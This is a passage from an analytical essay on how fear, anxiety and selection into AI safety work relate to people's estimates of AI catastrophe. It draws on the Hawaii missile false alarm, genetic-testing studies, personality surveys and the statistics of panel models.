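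A catastrophe estimate also depends on both how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how likely it is to be catastrophic if it does. Fear may affect only the second judgement. In an online survey of 630 people, Hengen and Alpers asked separately about the chance of encountering something frightening, such as a spider, and the chance that the encounter would go badly. More fearful people thought an encounter was more likely to go badly, but no more likely to happen. The difference was largest for the thing they personally feared, but it extended somewhat to the other things.

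Spiders are very different from superintelligence, and most of the respondents were women. But if the same pattern holds for AI, fear cannot raise someone's catastrophe estimate above the chance they give superintelligence of arriving. Suppose that before her terrible winter Hanna put the chance of superintelligence at 50% and the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence at 30%, which makes 15% overall. Even if fear convinced her that superintelligence would certainly be catastrophic, her estimate would rise only to 50%. To reach 60%, she must also have become more confident that superintelligence is coming, and on this evidence fear would not have caused that. Valentine's 2028 check would also be a poor way to detect the effect of fear, because it mostly tests whether people were wrong about when advanced AI will arrive.

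### When fear lowers the estimate

Fear can also make people worse at recognizing a threat. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants had to tell which of two kinds of pattern had appeared on a screen. In the first experiment, one kind meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds. In most of the others, the threat was a loss of money. Participants could not prevent the shock or loss, but they could earn a bonus for correct answers. They were still less accurate when the pattern was the threatening one.

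Participants made more of these errors when the pattern was hard to see, and people who reported more anxiety tended to make more of them. A larger bonus for accuracy reduced the errors only when participants could see the pattern better by making more effort. Evidence about AI catastrophe is much more ambiguous than a pattern on a screen, and nobody is paid for interpreting it correctly, so wishful thinking could easily affect people's beliefs about AI.

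People may behave similarly when the threat is more serious. Engelmann and colleagues cite research finding that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease, tend to be optimistic about their health and reluctant to be tested. One commenter on Valentine's 2022 post said they deliberately limited their contact with catastrophic risks to what was healthy for them, and had only skimmed the post because it made them feel awful. That may be sensible, but someone who does it will hear fewer of the arguments and may end up with a lower estimate.

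Some people who expect catastrophe say that others are calm because extinction is too overwhelming to take in. This explanation has the same weakness as Valentine's account, since a calm person can't easily prove that they aren't in denial. One calm reader of the 2022 post had worried that they might be in denial, so they tried to picture the catastrophe to see whether it would set off a suppressed emotion. They felt a quiet sadness but no panic.

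It is unclear why fear makes some people exaggerate a danger and others miss it. Part of the reason may be how much control they have over the danger. The participants waiting for a shock gained nothing by expecting it, whereas a student who fears failing can still revise. Hanna thinks her work might help to prevent a catastrophe, so she has a reason to keep thinking about the danger. Her brother, who works in a shop and can't do anything about AI, has much less reason to. People also seem to differ in temperament, since the same participants in the experiments tended to think wishfully from one trial to the next.

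If distress raises some people's estimates and lowers others', the correlation between distress and estimates could be weak even if the effects on individuals are fairly large. Researchers could test for this by surveying distressed and calm people and comparing how widely each group's estimates vary. The distressed group would give more very high and very low estimates, even if both groups had the same average.

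## Does believing in catastrophe make people distressed?

Believing in catastrophe probably does make people distressed, at least for a while. People who receive frightening news for reasons unrelated to their mood tend to become more distressed, but the increase is often small, and much of it fades within days or months. If people also get used to expecting an AI catastrophe, someone who has expected one for years may be no more distressed than anyone else, even if the belief was very painful at first.

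### From a forecast to a feeling

In psychology, an appraisal is a person's judgement of what an event means for them. In the psychologist Richard Lazarus's theory, people facing a possible threat judge how much it endangers what they care about and whether they can do anything about it. Fear is strongest when the harm seems likely, severe, near and beyond their control. If a loss seems certain, they may feel grief instead.

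A catastrophe estimate measures only how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Suppose Hanna and Tomas both put the chance at 60%. Hanna expects catastrophe within five years, wants children and thinks nobody can prevent it. Tomas expects it around 2070, when he would be over a hundred, and thinks his research might help. Hanna would probably be much more frightened than Tomas.

Ordinary death is a more familiar example. Nearly all adults are certain that they will die, and most of them get through the day without dread, partly because death seems far away and partly because they have known about it since childhood. (An AI catastrophe would also kill their children and end everything they hoped would outlast them, so being calm about one's own death may not help much.)

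To find out whether a belief causes distress, we need cases in which something other than mood changed the belief. Otherwise, any link between the two could arise because anxious people accept bad news more readily. The Harvard talk is little help because nobody measured the audience's mood. A false alarm in Hawaii and several studies of genetic testing are more useful.

### The missile alert in Hawaii

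At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent out a real missile warning during a drill. People were told by phone, television and radio to seek shelter. The agency retracted the warning 38 minutes later (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*). The mistake was unrelated to people's mood beforehand, and anyone who believed the warning had reason to think that a deadly threat was minutes away and that they could do little about it.

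The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver searched 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii for 114 words associated with anxiety, such as "afraid" and "worried". The tweets ran from six weeks before the false missile alert to 18 days after it. *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* (Warren, 2019) reports that about 3% of tweets contained one of these words on an ordinary day, compared with about 8% on the day of the alert. The share kept rising until the all-clear and then took two days to settle down.

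So the distress lasted much longer than the 38 minutes, although some people may have kept believing in the missile for a while. Silver told UCI News (2019) that some of them didn't know whether to trust the corrections. Tweets are a rough measure of mood, since a calm person discussing the alert might well use the word "scared". Still, a jump from 3% to 8% in one day is hard to explain unless many people were frightened.

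Jones and Silver also compared people by how anxious they had been before the alert. Medical Xpress' *Missile strike false alarm most stressful for less anxious Hawaiians, study finds* (2019) reports that the least anxious group took about 41 hours to settle and the middle group about 23, while the most anxious group settled almost immediately. Afterwards, anxiety was 2.5% higher than before the alert in the least anxious group and 10.5% lower in the most anxious group. Silver suggested that a brush with death had put the most anxious group's everyday worries into perspective.

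Regression to the mean could also explain the differences between the groups. Jones and Silver sorted people by their tweets before the alert, and the least anxious group had used no anxiety words in that period, so their level could only stay the same or rise. Some people in the most anxious group had probably had a bad six weeks and would have seemed calmer later even without the missile alert. The differences are therefore weak evidence about how temperament affects recovery.

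### Learning one's risk of Alzheimer's disease

Genetic testing is a closer comparison to AI forecasts, because a healthy person can learn from a test about a serious threat that may be decades away and that they can do little to prevent. Anxiety cannot cause the test result, because it cannot change which genes someone inherited.

*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial called REVEAL. The researchers recruited 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's and tested them for ε4, a version of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease. They randomly chose 111 participants to learn their result and told the other 51 only the general risk for people with an affected parent.

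Over the following year, the average anxiety score was 4.5 among people who learned their result and 4.4 among those who did not, on a scale from 0 to 63. The scores for depression were just as close. But some people who learned their result got good news and others got bad news, so the effects could have cancelled out. It is more informative to compare these groups separately. These were their average scores for distress about the test, on a scale from 0 to 75:

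| Group | 6 weeks | 6 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned they had ε4 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Learned they did not have it | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Did not learn their result | 6.7 | 8.9 | 7.7 |

After a year, people who got bad news were still 3.4 points more distressed about the test than people who got good news, though the gap could just about be due to chance. Green and colleagues consider a 5-point difference clinically meaningful. Most of the lasting gap seems to come from relief among people without ε4. People with ε4 were slightly more distressed at six weeks than people who did not learn their result, but no more distressed at six months. General anxiety after a year was almost the same after good news (4.2) as after bad news (4.4).

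The 3.4-point difference is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the standard errors Green and colleagues report. If we surveyed these people a year after the test, we would find a correlation of about 0.2 between having had bad news and being distressed about it, and almost no correlation between bad news and general anxiety. Correlations between anxiety and fear of AI are also around 0.2. A belief can therefore cause distress without producing a strong correlation, and a researcher who measured only general anxiety could miss the effect.

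People's anxiety before the test was strongly related to their anxiety afterwards. The researchers checked on the welfare of thirteen people because of their scores, and none of them blamed the test, mentioning instead family illness, stress at work and other personal troubles. An AI safety researcher who expects catastrophe and feels terrible may likewise feel that way because of something else, such as a demanding job.

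The trial probably understates how much bad news can hurt. The participants wanted to know their results, and Green and colleagues excluded anyone with very high anxiety or depression scores. They also had a genetic counsellor to explain everything, whereas many people come across arguments for AI catastrophe alone and online. *CONNECT4 APOE* describes a later REVEAL trial in which a short brochure worked about as well as extensive counselling, but a counsellor still gave people their results.

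Distress about a test can last longer with other diseases. In *Factors associated with genetic testing distress in patients tested for Lynch Syndrome*, people were tested for gene variants that raise the risk of cancer. A year later, distress about the test was still higher among those who had received a positive or unclear result, or who had expected beforehand to have such a variant. Lasting depression seems to be less common. According to *Assessing Psychological Morbidity in Cancer-Unaffected BRCA1/2 Pathogenic Variant Carriers*, a review of studies of people with a high inherited risk of breast and ovarian cancer, learning the result generally did not increase depressive symptoms, though in one study depression scores stayed above their earlier level for up to two years.

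### When the bad news is nearly certain

ε4 only raises a person's risk. Huntington's disease is a harsher case, because almost everyone with the gene will develop it unless they die of something else first. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of having the gene, and the test moves that probability close to 0% or 100%.

Dutch researchers followed people who took this test from the late 1980s onwards and measured their hopelessness on a scale from 0 to 20. One week after the results, hopelessness had risen by an average of 1.7 points among carriers of the gene and fallen by 1.3 among non-carriers, a gap of 3 points. The gap had shrunk to 1.5 points after six months and was still 1.5 after three years.

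The researchers concluded that the effect on hopelessness had disappeared, because the later gaps were not statistically significant. But only 17 carriers had hopelessness scores at three years, which is too few to distinguish half of the original effect from no effect. A safer conclusion is that at least half of the effect faded.

Some of this adaptation may have been avoidance. Six months after the test, carriers were trying harder than before to avoid thoughts and reminders of the disease, and they had fewer unwanted thoughts about it. Someone who works on AI risk all day has less chance to adapt this way.

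People may also become calmer by coming to believe the news less. Researchers in Baltimore found that carriers who had been told their risk was over 95% put it at about 60% six months later. If people who expect an AI catastrophe do the same, those who still give high estimates after a few years will tend to be the ones who could bear them, so a survey might find them fairly calm.

Adaptation does not always last. A longer Dutch study followed 142 people who had taken the Huntington's test, and 104 partners, for up to ten years. Carriers' outlook improved somewhat in the first two or three years but got worse as they approached the usual age of onset. Early Huntington's can itself affect mood, but the carriers' partners became more pessimistic too. The carriers who dropped out had been more distressed before the test than those who stayed, so studies like this probably underestimate the harm.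 Someone who expects AI to kill everyone around 2030 may likewise be more distressed in 2029 than in 2026, even if their estimate stays the same.

### Why the probability is a poor guide

In a small 2008 study, *Comparing test-specific distress of susceptibility versus deterministic genetic testing for Alzheimer's disease*, people who learned that they had a mutation that makes Alzheimer's almost certain were about as distressed by the result as people who learned only that their risk was raised. Most participants who received results were not clinically distressed a year later.

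The medical news site MDedge reports a similar finding from three REVEAL trials with 648 participants. People with two copies of ε4 face a higher risk than people with one copy, but their distress did not differ significantly. However, only 28 people had two copies, and they may not have felt much more at risk than those with one. A year later, 72% of them rated their risk as high or very high, compared with 64% of people with one copy.

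Bad news can even reduce distress. Researchers in Vancouver found that people who had taken the Huntington's test were doing better psychologically six months later than people who had not, whatever their result. Carriers' chance of having the gene had roughly doubled, but they were no longer waiting to find out. The study did not assign people to testing at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if uncertainty contributes to distress, someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% could be more anxious than someone at 95%, though the second person might be sadder.

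Distress also depends on what a person stands to lose. The first Dutch study compared carriers' partners who had children with those who did not. Before the test, the two groups were about equally distressed. One week after the result, the parents were more hopeless and had more distressing thoughts about the disease than the partners without children. Everyone in the comparison had learned the same thing about their partner, but the parents had also learned that each of their children had a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. The comparison included only 20 partners, so it is weak evidence, but the result is what appraisal theory predicts.

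### What people say about becoming convinced

Several people have described what happened when they or others came to believe in AI risk, but their accounts are testimony rather than measurements. People who had a dramatic experience are more likely to write about it, and they may misremember how they felt before.

Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR with Valentine and others, says she has talked with hundreds of people who were coming to take seriously the idea that AI could soon transform or end human life. A reader's comment on Valentine's 2022 post quotes her guess that this process is "often even more disruptive than is losing a childhood religion". Some people stopped believing they were allowed to rest. Others could no longer enjoy an afternoon at the beach, or agonised over whether to buy a hot cocoa when the money might go to something important.

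Much of this sounds more like guilt than fear, so a standard anxiety questionnaire might miss it. Salamon may also have heard more from people who were struggling, since those who weren't upset by the idea had less to discuss. But she saw many people around the time their beliefs changed, which is when this kind of distress should be easiest to see.

Another LessWrong user had trouble sleeping while reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, before bed. They didn't connect the two until their girlfriend suggested it, and they slept well again after they stopped reading the book. They still think advanced AI may arrive within a few years, so it doesn't seem that they slept better because they stopped worrying about its arrival. Thinking about catastrophe at bedtime may have been the problem. If so, two people with the same estimate could sleep very differently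 depending on what they read before bed.

A third account describes a fairly complete recovery. At 21, the writer read "AGI Ruin", an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI is likely to kill everyone. They spent nearly a year burned out, and wept at night as they imagined losing everyone they loved. By 24 they still took the risk seriously and were working on AI safety, but they were much calmer, with only flashes of the old terror. They say they have always been prone to fear and existential dread, so the essay may have upset them more than most readers.

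Not everyone reports a bad period. One commenter had put the chance of AI doom above 50% for a few years and said their mental health had been fine, as far as they could tell. They argued that expecting AI doom is more like not believing in an afterlife than like having a terminal illness, because it brings no pain or disability and the doom is probably still years away. Both differences concern how the commenter appraised the prospect, since their estimate was as high as that of many people who are terrified.

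### What adaptation does to a survey

If people get used to a frightening belief, the correlation between catastrophe estimates and distress will depend on when they formed their estimates. Suppose that becoming convinced of AI risk immediately raises a person's distress by one standard deviation, and that half of the remaining increase fades every six months (an illustrative figure). We survey 500 people, half of whom are convinced.

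If the convinced half changed their minds last week, they will be one standard deviation more distressed than the others, and the correlation between conviction and distress will be about 0.45. If they changed their minds two years ago, the increase in distress will have halved four times, to about 0.06 standard deviations, and the correlation will be about 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of 500 people. The belief initially caused the same amount of distress in both cases.

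A weak correlation between estimates and distress among people who have worked in AI safety for years is therefore poor evidence against the idea that high estimates cause distress. Asking when people last changed their estimates may be more useful. Someone whose estimate rose from 5% to 25% last month could easily be more distressed than someone whose estimate has been 60% since 2020.

A person learns the result of a genetic test once, but someone who follows AI may have to adjust to a frightening new model or a colleague's gloomier forecast every few weeks, and each one could bring the distress back. But people may also get used to frightening news. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* reports that people became less sensitive to it during the pandemic, although its measure is anxious words in tweets, as in the Hawaii study.

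Adaptation also makes some long-lasting distress harder to explain by the belief alone. Suppose Hanna has put the chance of catastrophe at 60% for six years and still sleeps badly. The shock of first reaching that estimate should mostly have worn off. Each new model may frighten her again, or she might sleep badly in any career.

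## Are anxious people drawn to AI safety work?

There is no good evidence that anxious people are more likely than others to enter AI safety. One survey found that researchers in the field were more neurotic than average, but its comparison group was poor. A larger survey with a better comparison group found that men in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with AI safety, were calmer than average. Many people in the field find the work distressing, but the cause may be their working conditions rather than their temperament or their forecasts.

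### Two surveys that disagree

In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It recruited nearly all of them through a LessWrong post. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that the researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism. It suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of why people take an interest in AI safety.

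The "general population" in this comparison was 3,565 Brazilians. Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues recruited them through social media and university emails in late 2020 for *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions* (2023), which tested a personality questionnaire. More than 70% of them were women, whereas 84% of AE Studio's researchers were men. This mismatch can't explain the result. Women tend to score higher on neuroticism, so a mostly female comparison group should have made the researchers look less neurotic.

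The gap might arise because people in different countries answer the same questions differently, or because the two sets of scores are on different scales. The Brazilians answered each question from 1 to 5, but their published norms run from 0 to 5. The alignment researchers also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and a mismatch between scales could raise several trait scores at once.

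Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many consider AI one of the most important problems. About 1,500 effective altruists answered personality questions in the 2018 EA Survey. Their results were published in 2024, partly in response to AE Studio's personality results. The analysts compared respondents with members of the public of the same sex and a similar age. Male effective altruists were less neurotic than other men, by 0.39 standard deviations at ages 21 to 30 and 0.37 at ages 31 to 40. With a gap of that size, about 65% of men in general would score higher on neuroticism than the average man in the survey. There was no clear difference among women.

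Selection doesn't have to be very strong to produce a gap of 0.37 standard deviations. If neuroticism follows a bell curve and each extra standard deviation multiplies a man's chance of being an effective altruist by the same factor, that factor would be about 0.69. A man one standard deviation more neurotic than another would then be about 31% less likely to be an effective altruist.

The EA Survey has weaknesses too. It measured neuroticism with only two questions, which asked how well "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable" described respondents. Most respondents were probably not AI safety researchers, so both surveys could be right if alignment researchers are anxious and other effective altruists are calm.

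But AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, all of whom spent at least five hours a week on a cause, and they too scored higher on neuroticism than the Brazilians. EA Survey respondents who volunteered more than five hours a week still scored lower than AE Studio's group. The two surveys therefore probably conflict mostly because they used different questionnaires, comparison groups and ways of finding respondents. The EA Survey is better evidence about effective altruists because its comparison was matched for age and sex, but nobody has made a similar comparison for AI safety researchers.

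Neither group appears to have a newer personality survey. The EA Survey dropped its personality questions after 2018 because other questions were more useful for decisions. AE Studio has published its anonymised data, so somebody could compare the researchers it surveyed with young men from similar countries who took the same questionnaire.

Both surveys also looked for links between temperament and opinions. Berg and colleagues could use researchers' personality and moral values to predict their views on alignment better than chance. The most useful predictor of support for pausing AI development was how much a person valued liberty. Berg and colleagues did not report estimates of the chance of catastrophe, so their results do not show whether more neurotic researchers were more pessimistic about it.

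Among effective altruists, neuroticism was not reliably associated with prioritizing AI and other threats to humanity's future over poverty and mental health. If anxiety drew effective altruists to AI safety in particular, we might expect more neurotic members to give these threats higher priority. But the measure combined AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and everyone in the sample had already joined the movement.

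### Joining, staying and changing

A survey of current staff can't show whether an AI safety organisation attracts anxious people. Suppose 40 of its 100 employees are anxious. All 40 may have been anxious when they joined. Or perhaps only 20 were, and the work made the other 20 anxious. Or the organisation may have hired 140 people, 40 of them anxious, and then lost 40 calm ones to better-paid jobs. The survey would give the same result in all three cases, but the organisation might have attracted anxious people only in the first.

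A field can also attract calm people and then make them anxious. One reader of the EA Survey results compared effective altruism to air traffic control, a stressful job that anxious people may avoid. The reader thought neurotic people might dislike the movement's tolerance of risk, its reliance on grants and its habit of asking whether a project is working. The survey's analysts doubted that involvement in the movement had much effect on how people described their personalities, but they could not tell whether fewer neurotic people were joining or more of them were leaving.

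People's temperaments may also affect who rises within the field. About 18% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample were leading or helping to lead an organisation, and some of these leaders were extremely optimistic. The questions were about general optimism, such as seeing the glass as half full, rather than optimism about AI. Optimists may be more willing to start organisations, or success may have made the leaders more optimistic. The field could therefore recruit anxious people and still have optimistic leaders, though this evidence comes from only about 22 leaders.

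Surveys of current members also miss anyone the work has driven away. According to *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, most respondents to the 2022 EA Survey said effective altruism had a neutral or good effect on their mental health, but all of them had stayed in the movement long enough to take the survey. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* reports that, among 303 respondents to an earlier survey, the more involved people had slightly better mental health, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, the reason may be that good mental health helps people stay involved.

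### What people in the field find hard

In 2026, Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, surveyed about 80 people who worked on AI safety, other threats to humanity, animal welfare and similar causes. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Greenberg told the 80,000 Hours podcast that very few had a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But the median respondent chose six difficulties from a list, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. These are some of the difficulties they reported:

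| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that they are not good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Someone in almost any demanding job could have the most common problems on this list. Fear of death, the listed problem closest to fear of extinction, was much less common than trouble switching off. Some of the guilt seems to come from the size of the causes people work on. One respondent said that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Someone trying to end factory farming could feel the same way, and the published results don't separate AI safety from the other causes.

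The percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole. Clearer Thinking advertised the survey as about "psychological challenges", and people who have had them are more likely to click. The advertisement also invited people who had left this kind of work, which is an advantage over surveys that reach only people who stayed.

The survey didn't measure how anxious people were before they started work. Greenberg has always been a worrier and expects to remain one, so Greenberg's anxiety came first. Greenberg also thinks that subjects like AI risk trouble people who aren't natural worriers. Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's interviewer, says some respondents became less anxious once they began concrete work. If so, a frightened person might take a job in AI safety partly for relief, and would be calmer when surveyed a year later than when they applied.

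### Extinction or insecure jobs?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that these results resembled those of surveys of young academics. In an international survey of 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD), 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work. In a study of 302 Australian PhD students, 42% often felt like imposters. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety find it flattering to blame their distress on the importance of their work. A more ordinary explanation is that they work long hours and compete for status and a small number of good jobs.

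The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions. *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students* found that 40.6% of 1,265 doctoral students in Barcelona met the threshold for anxiety on a clinical questionnaire, which is a much stricter test than ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list.

Another commenter replied that academia is notorious for poor pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed as academics, something else must be the cause, and the threat of extinction is an obvious candidate.

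The first commenter answered that many jobs in AI safety are insecure too. A 2025 estimate put the staff of AI safety organisations at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, which is probably too low. Training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. The first figure counts staff at one time and the second counts places over a year, so their ratio means little. Among 647 people who had completed a fellowship, about a fifth had done more than one. Like postdocs, many fellows have to keep applying for their next position.

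A smaller survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand supports this view. Slightly over half hoped to work in AI safety, and the rest already did. The biggest obstacle they reported was a lack of well-paid local jobs, followed by a lack of mentors. About 72% felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes. Respondents also answered a question about negative emotions, but the examples it gave were low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure, so the answers don't show how many people were frightened of AI.

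The best evidence that a job like this can cause distress comes from Swedish prescription records that go back to before people started their PhDs. *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) found that future PhD students used psychiatric medication at about the same rate as similar people with master's degrees. Their use rose after they started. By the fifth year it was 40% higher than before the PhD, and it then fell notably, around the time the average student finishes. This suggests that doing a PhD harmed some people's mental health, rather than that PhDs attracted people who were already unwell.

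Other studies suggest a smaller effect or a mixture of causes. *A Longitudinal Study of Mental Wellbeing in Students in Aotearoa New Zealand* reports that students who began a PhD ended up with lower wellbeing than those who did not, but mainly because the others' wellbeing improved. *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction* describes a survey in which 27% of doctoral researchers had at some point been diagnosed with a mental disorder, more than half of them before starting the PhD. Yet 51% of respondents thought their current problems were at least partly related to the PhD.

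Surveys may also exaggerate how common serious problems are. In *PhD Studies Hurt Mental Health, But Less than Previously Feared*, Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues found that about 7% of Swedish PhD students received medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, and about 5% for anxiety. These rates were less than a third of those in earlier surveys, partly because many distressed people never see a doctor.

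The choice of comparison group also matters. According to *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health*, an earlier version of the first Swedish study, PhD students collected more psychiatric medication than similar people with master's degrees but less than similar people in the general population. AI safety researchers might likewise be more anxious than other graduates but less anxious than the general population.

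A high estimate can also cause distress by leading someone to accept poor working conditions. If Hanna thinks there is a 60% chance of catastrophe and that her work might help, she may work at weekends, skip holidays and accept a three-month fellowship that she would otherwise refuse. She could become exhausted while rarely feeling dread. Her job would be the immediate cause, but she would not have worked like that if her estimate were 1%, so the estimate-first explanation would be partly right.

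Investigators could compare AI safety researchers on short fellowships with postdocs on equally short contracts and with AI safety researchers in permanent jobs. If insecure work is the main cause of distress, the fellows should be about as distressed as the postdocs, and the permanent researchers should be much less distressed. If the permanent researchers are just as distressed as the fellows, the forecasts are a more likely cause, though long hours may also explain the permanent researchers' distress.

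### How selection can create or hide a correlation

Even if anxious people are more likely to enter AI safety, the anxious members of the field need not give higher estimates than the calm ones. Imagine a population of 100,000 people. Of these, 20% are anxious and 10% have high catastrophe estimates, and the two are unrelated. The table shows how many people would join AI safety under two sets of made-up joining rates:

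| Group | People | Members in case A | Members in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither anxious nor high estimate | 72,000 | 72 (0.1%) | 72 (0.1%) |
| Anxious only | 18,000 | 90 (0.5%) | 180 (1%) |
| High estimate only | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 400 (5%) |
| Both | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 120 (6%) |

In case A, 56% of the field's 522 members are anxious and 69% have high estimates, both far higher than in the population. But anxiety and high estimates are unrelated within the field, since 69% of anxious members (200 of 290) and 69% of calm members (160 of 232) have high estimates.

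Now suppose an investigator surveys all 522 members together with 522 random members of the public. In this sample, 53% of the anxious people have high estimates, compared with 31% of the calm people. This correlation appears only because the investigator combined two groups, one of which has more anxious people and more people with high estimates. A survey of a blog's readers could produce the same effect if some of them work in AI safety and most do not.

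In case B, anxiety and high estimates are negatively correlated within the field. 40% of the anxious members have high estimates (120 of 300), compared with 85% of the calm members (400 of 472). This could happen if either anxiety or a high estimate is usually enough to bring someone into the field, so that having both makes little difference.

The result depends on how the two influences on joining combine. Researchers often measure the relation between two such traits with an odds ratio. Here this is the odds that an anxious person has a high estimate, divided by the same odds for a calm person, and a value of 1 means no relation. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, explain how selection changes it. In this example, the odds ratio within the field is the odds ratio in the population multiplied by

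(rate for neither × rate for both) / (rate for anxious only × rate for high estimate only).

In case A, this factor is (0.1 × 10) / (0.5 × 2) = 1, so selection doesn't change the odds ratio, because being anxious makes people five times as likely to join whether or not they have a high estimate. In case B, the factor is (0.1 × 6) / (1 × 5) = 0.12, which produces a strong negative relation. If 20% of people with both traits joined in case A instead of 10%, the factor would be 2, and high estimates would be more common among anxious members (82%) than among calm ones (69%).

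Nobody knows the real rates at which people join the field. The correlation could plausibly be positive, because anxiety gives people little reason to work on AI unless they also think AI is dangerous, and concrete work may relieve the fear of those who do. It could also plausibly be negative, because people who are both anxious and convinced of the danger may find the subject unbearable and choose other work.

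High estimates almost certainly draw people into AI safety work, and so may the belief that highly capable AI is near, as a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out. In that February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. But this doesn't show whether anxiety also draws people in.

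People leaving the field can have the same effect as people joining it. Munafò and colleagues make a similar point about people who drop out of studies. Suppose half of the anxious members with high estimates in case A burn out and leave. Of the 190 anxious members who remain, only 100 (53%) would have high estimates, while 69% of calm members still would. The correlation would become negative even though nobody's estimate or temperament had changed.

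Selection into AI safety can't explain the weak correlations between neuroticism and fear of AI in the general public, since hardly any of the public works in the field. It also can't explain why someone becomes anxious, or raises their estimate, years after joining the field.

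## What would following the same people over time show?

Following people for several years could show whether distress or catastrophe estimates tend to rise first, and whether people who enter AI safety were already anxious. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Researchers have tracked fears of nuclear war, COVID-19 and climate change over time, with mixed results. The statistical model they use most often can easily produce an effect where none exists.

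### What each explanation predicts

A panel, a study that surveys the same people repeatedly, could tell Hanna's three histories apart if it had started when she was eighteen.

| Explanation | What changes first | What happens next | Before entering AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress-first | Distress | The estimate rises over weeks or months | No particular difference between entrants and others |
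| Estimate-first | The estimate | Distress rises, then probably fades | No particular difference in anxiety |
| Selection | Neither | Neither affects the other | Entrants are already more anxious than people who stay out |
| Common cause | Both, at about the same time | Both fall if the cause goes away, though the estimate may stay up | Depends on the cause |
| Feedback loop | Either | A rise in one leads to a rise in the other | Depends on when the loop began |

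The panel has to begin before people enter the field, because once there they may get used to expecting catastrophe or become anxious at work. It also has to include people who never enter it, such as Hanna's cheerful friend at the bank.

Even then, the change that comes first may not have caused the second. Suppose Hanna reads a worrying paper in March, feels uneasy about it for weeks and revises her estimate only in April. Her distress rose first, but the paper caused both changes.

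### The usual model and its main fault

The standard tool for this kind of data is the cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 medical and psychological articles in which it made up more than 90% of the models for two variables that might affect each other. It consists of two equations:

estimate now = a + b × (estimate last time) + c × (distress last time) + error

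distress now = d + e × (distress last time) + f × (estimate last time) + error

The cross-lagged effects are c and f. If c is 0.1 and both variables are in standard deviations, a person who was one standard deviation more distressed last time than someone who gave the same estimate will now give an estimate 0.1 standard deviations higher, on average. A positive c with an f of zero would seem to support the distress-first explanation, and the reverse would seem to support the estimate-first explanation.

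The model can give positive values for both even when neither variable affects the other. Suppose everyone has a usual level of distress and a usual estimate, which never change and account for half of the variation in people's answers. The other half is noise from things like a bad night or a careless answer, and is new in every survey. Suppose also that people's usual distress and usual estimates correlate at 0.6, perhaps because some temperaments raise both.

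An estimate will then correlate at 0.5 with the same person's estimate in the next survey, because only the stable half carries over. Distress and estimates will correlate at 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), whether they come from the same survey or different ones. The standard formula for a regression with two predictors gives

c = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.15 / 0.91 ≈ 0.16

and f is the same. In a panel of 500 people the standard error would be about 0.04, so an investigator would seem to have strong evidence of a feedback loop that doesn't exist.

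For example, suppose that distressed people usually give higher estimates, and that Hanna and Tomas both give an estimate of 20% in March, but Hanna is much more distressed. Then 20% is probably low for Hanna, and by June she will tend to return to her usual, higher number. The investigator sees that both started from the same estimate and that the distressed person's estimate rose, and concludes that distress raised it.

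Better questionnaires would reduce this error but not eliminate it. If 90% of the variation were stable instead of 50%, c would still be about 0.08.

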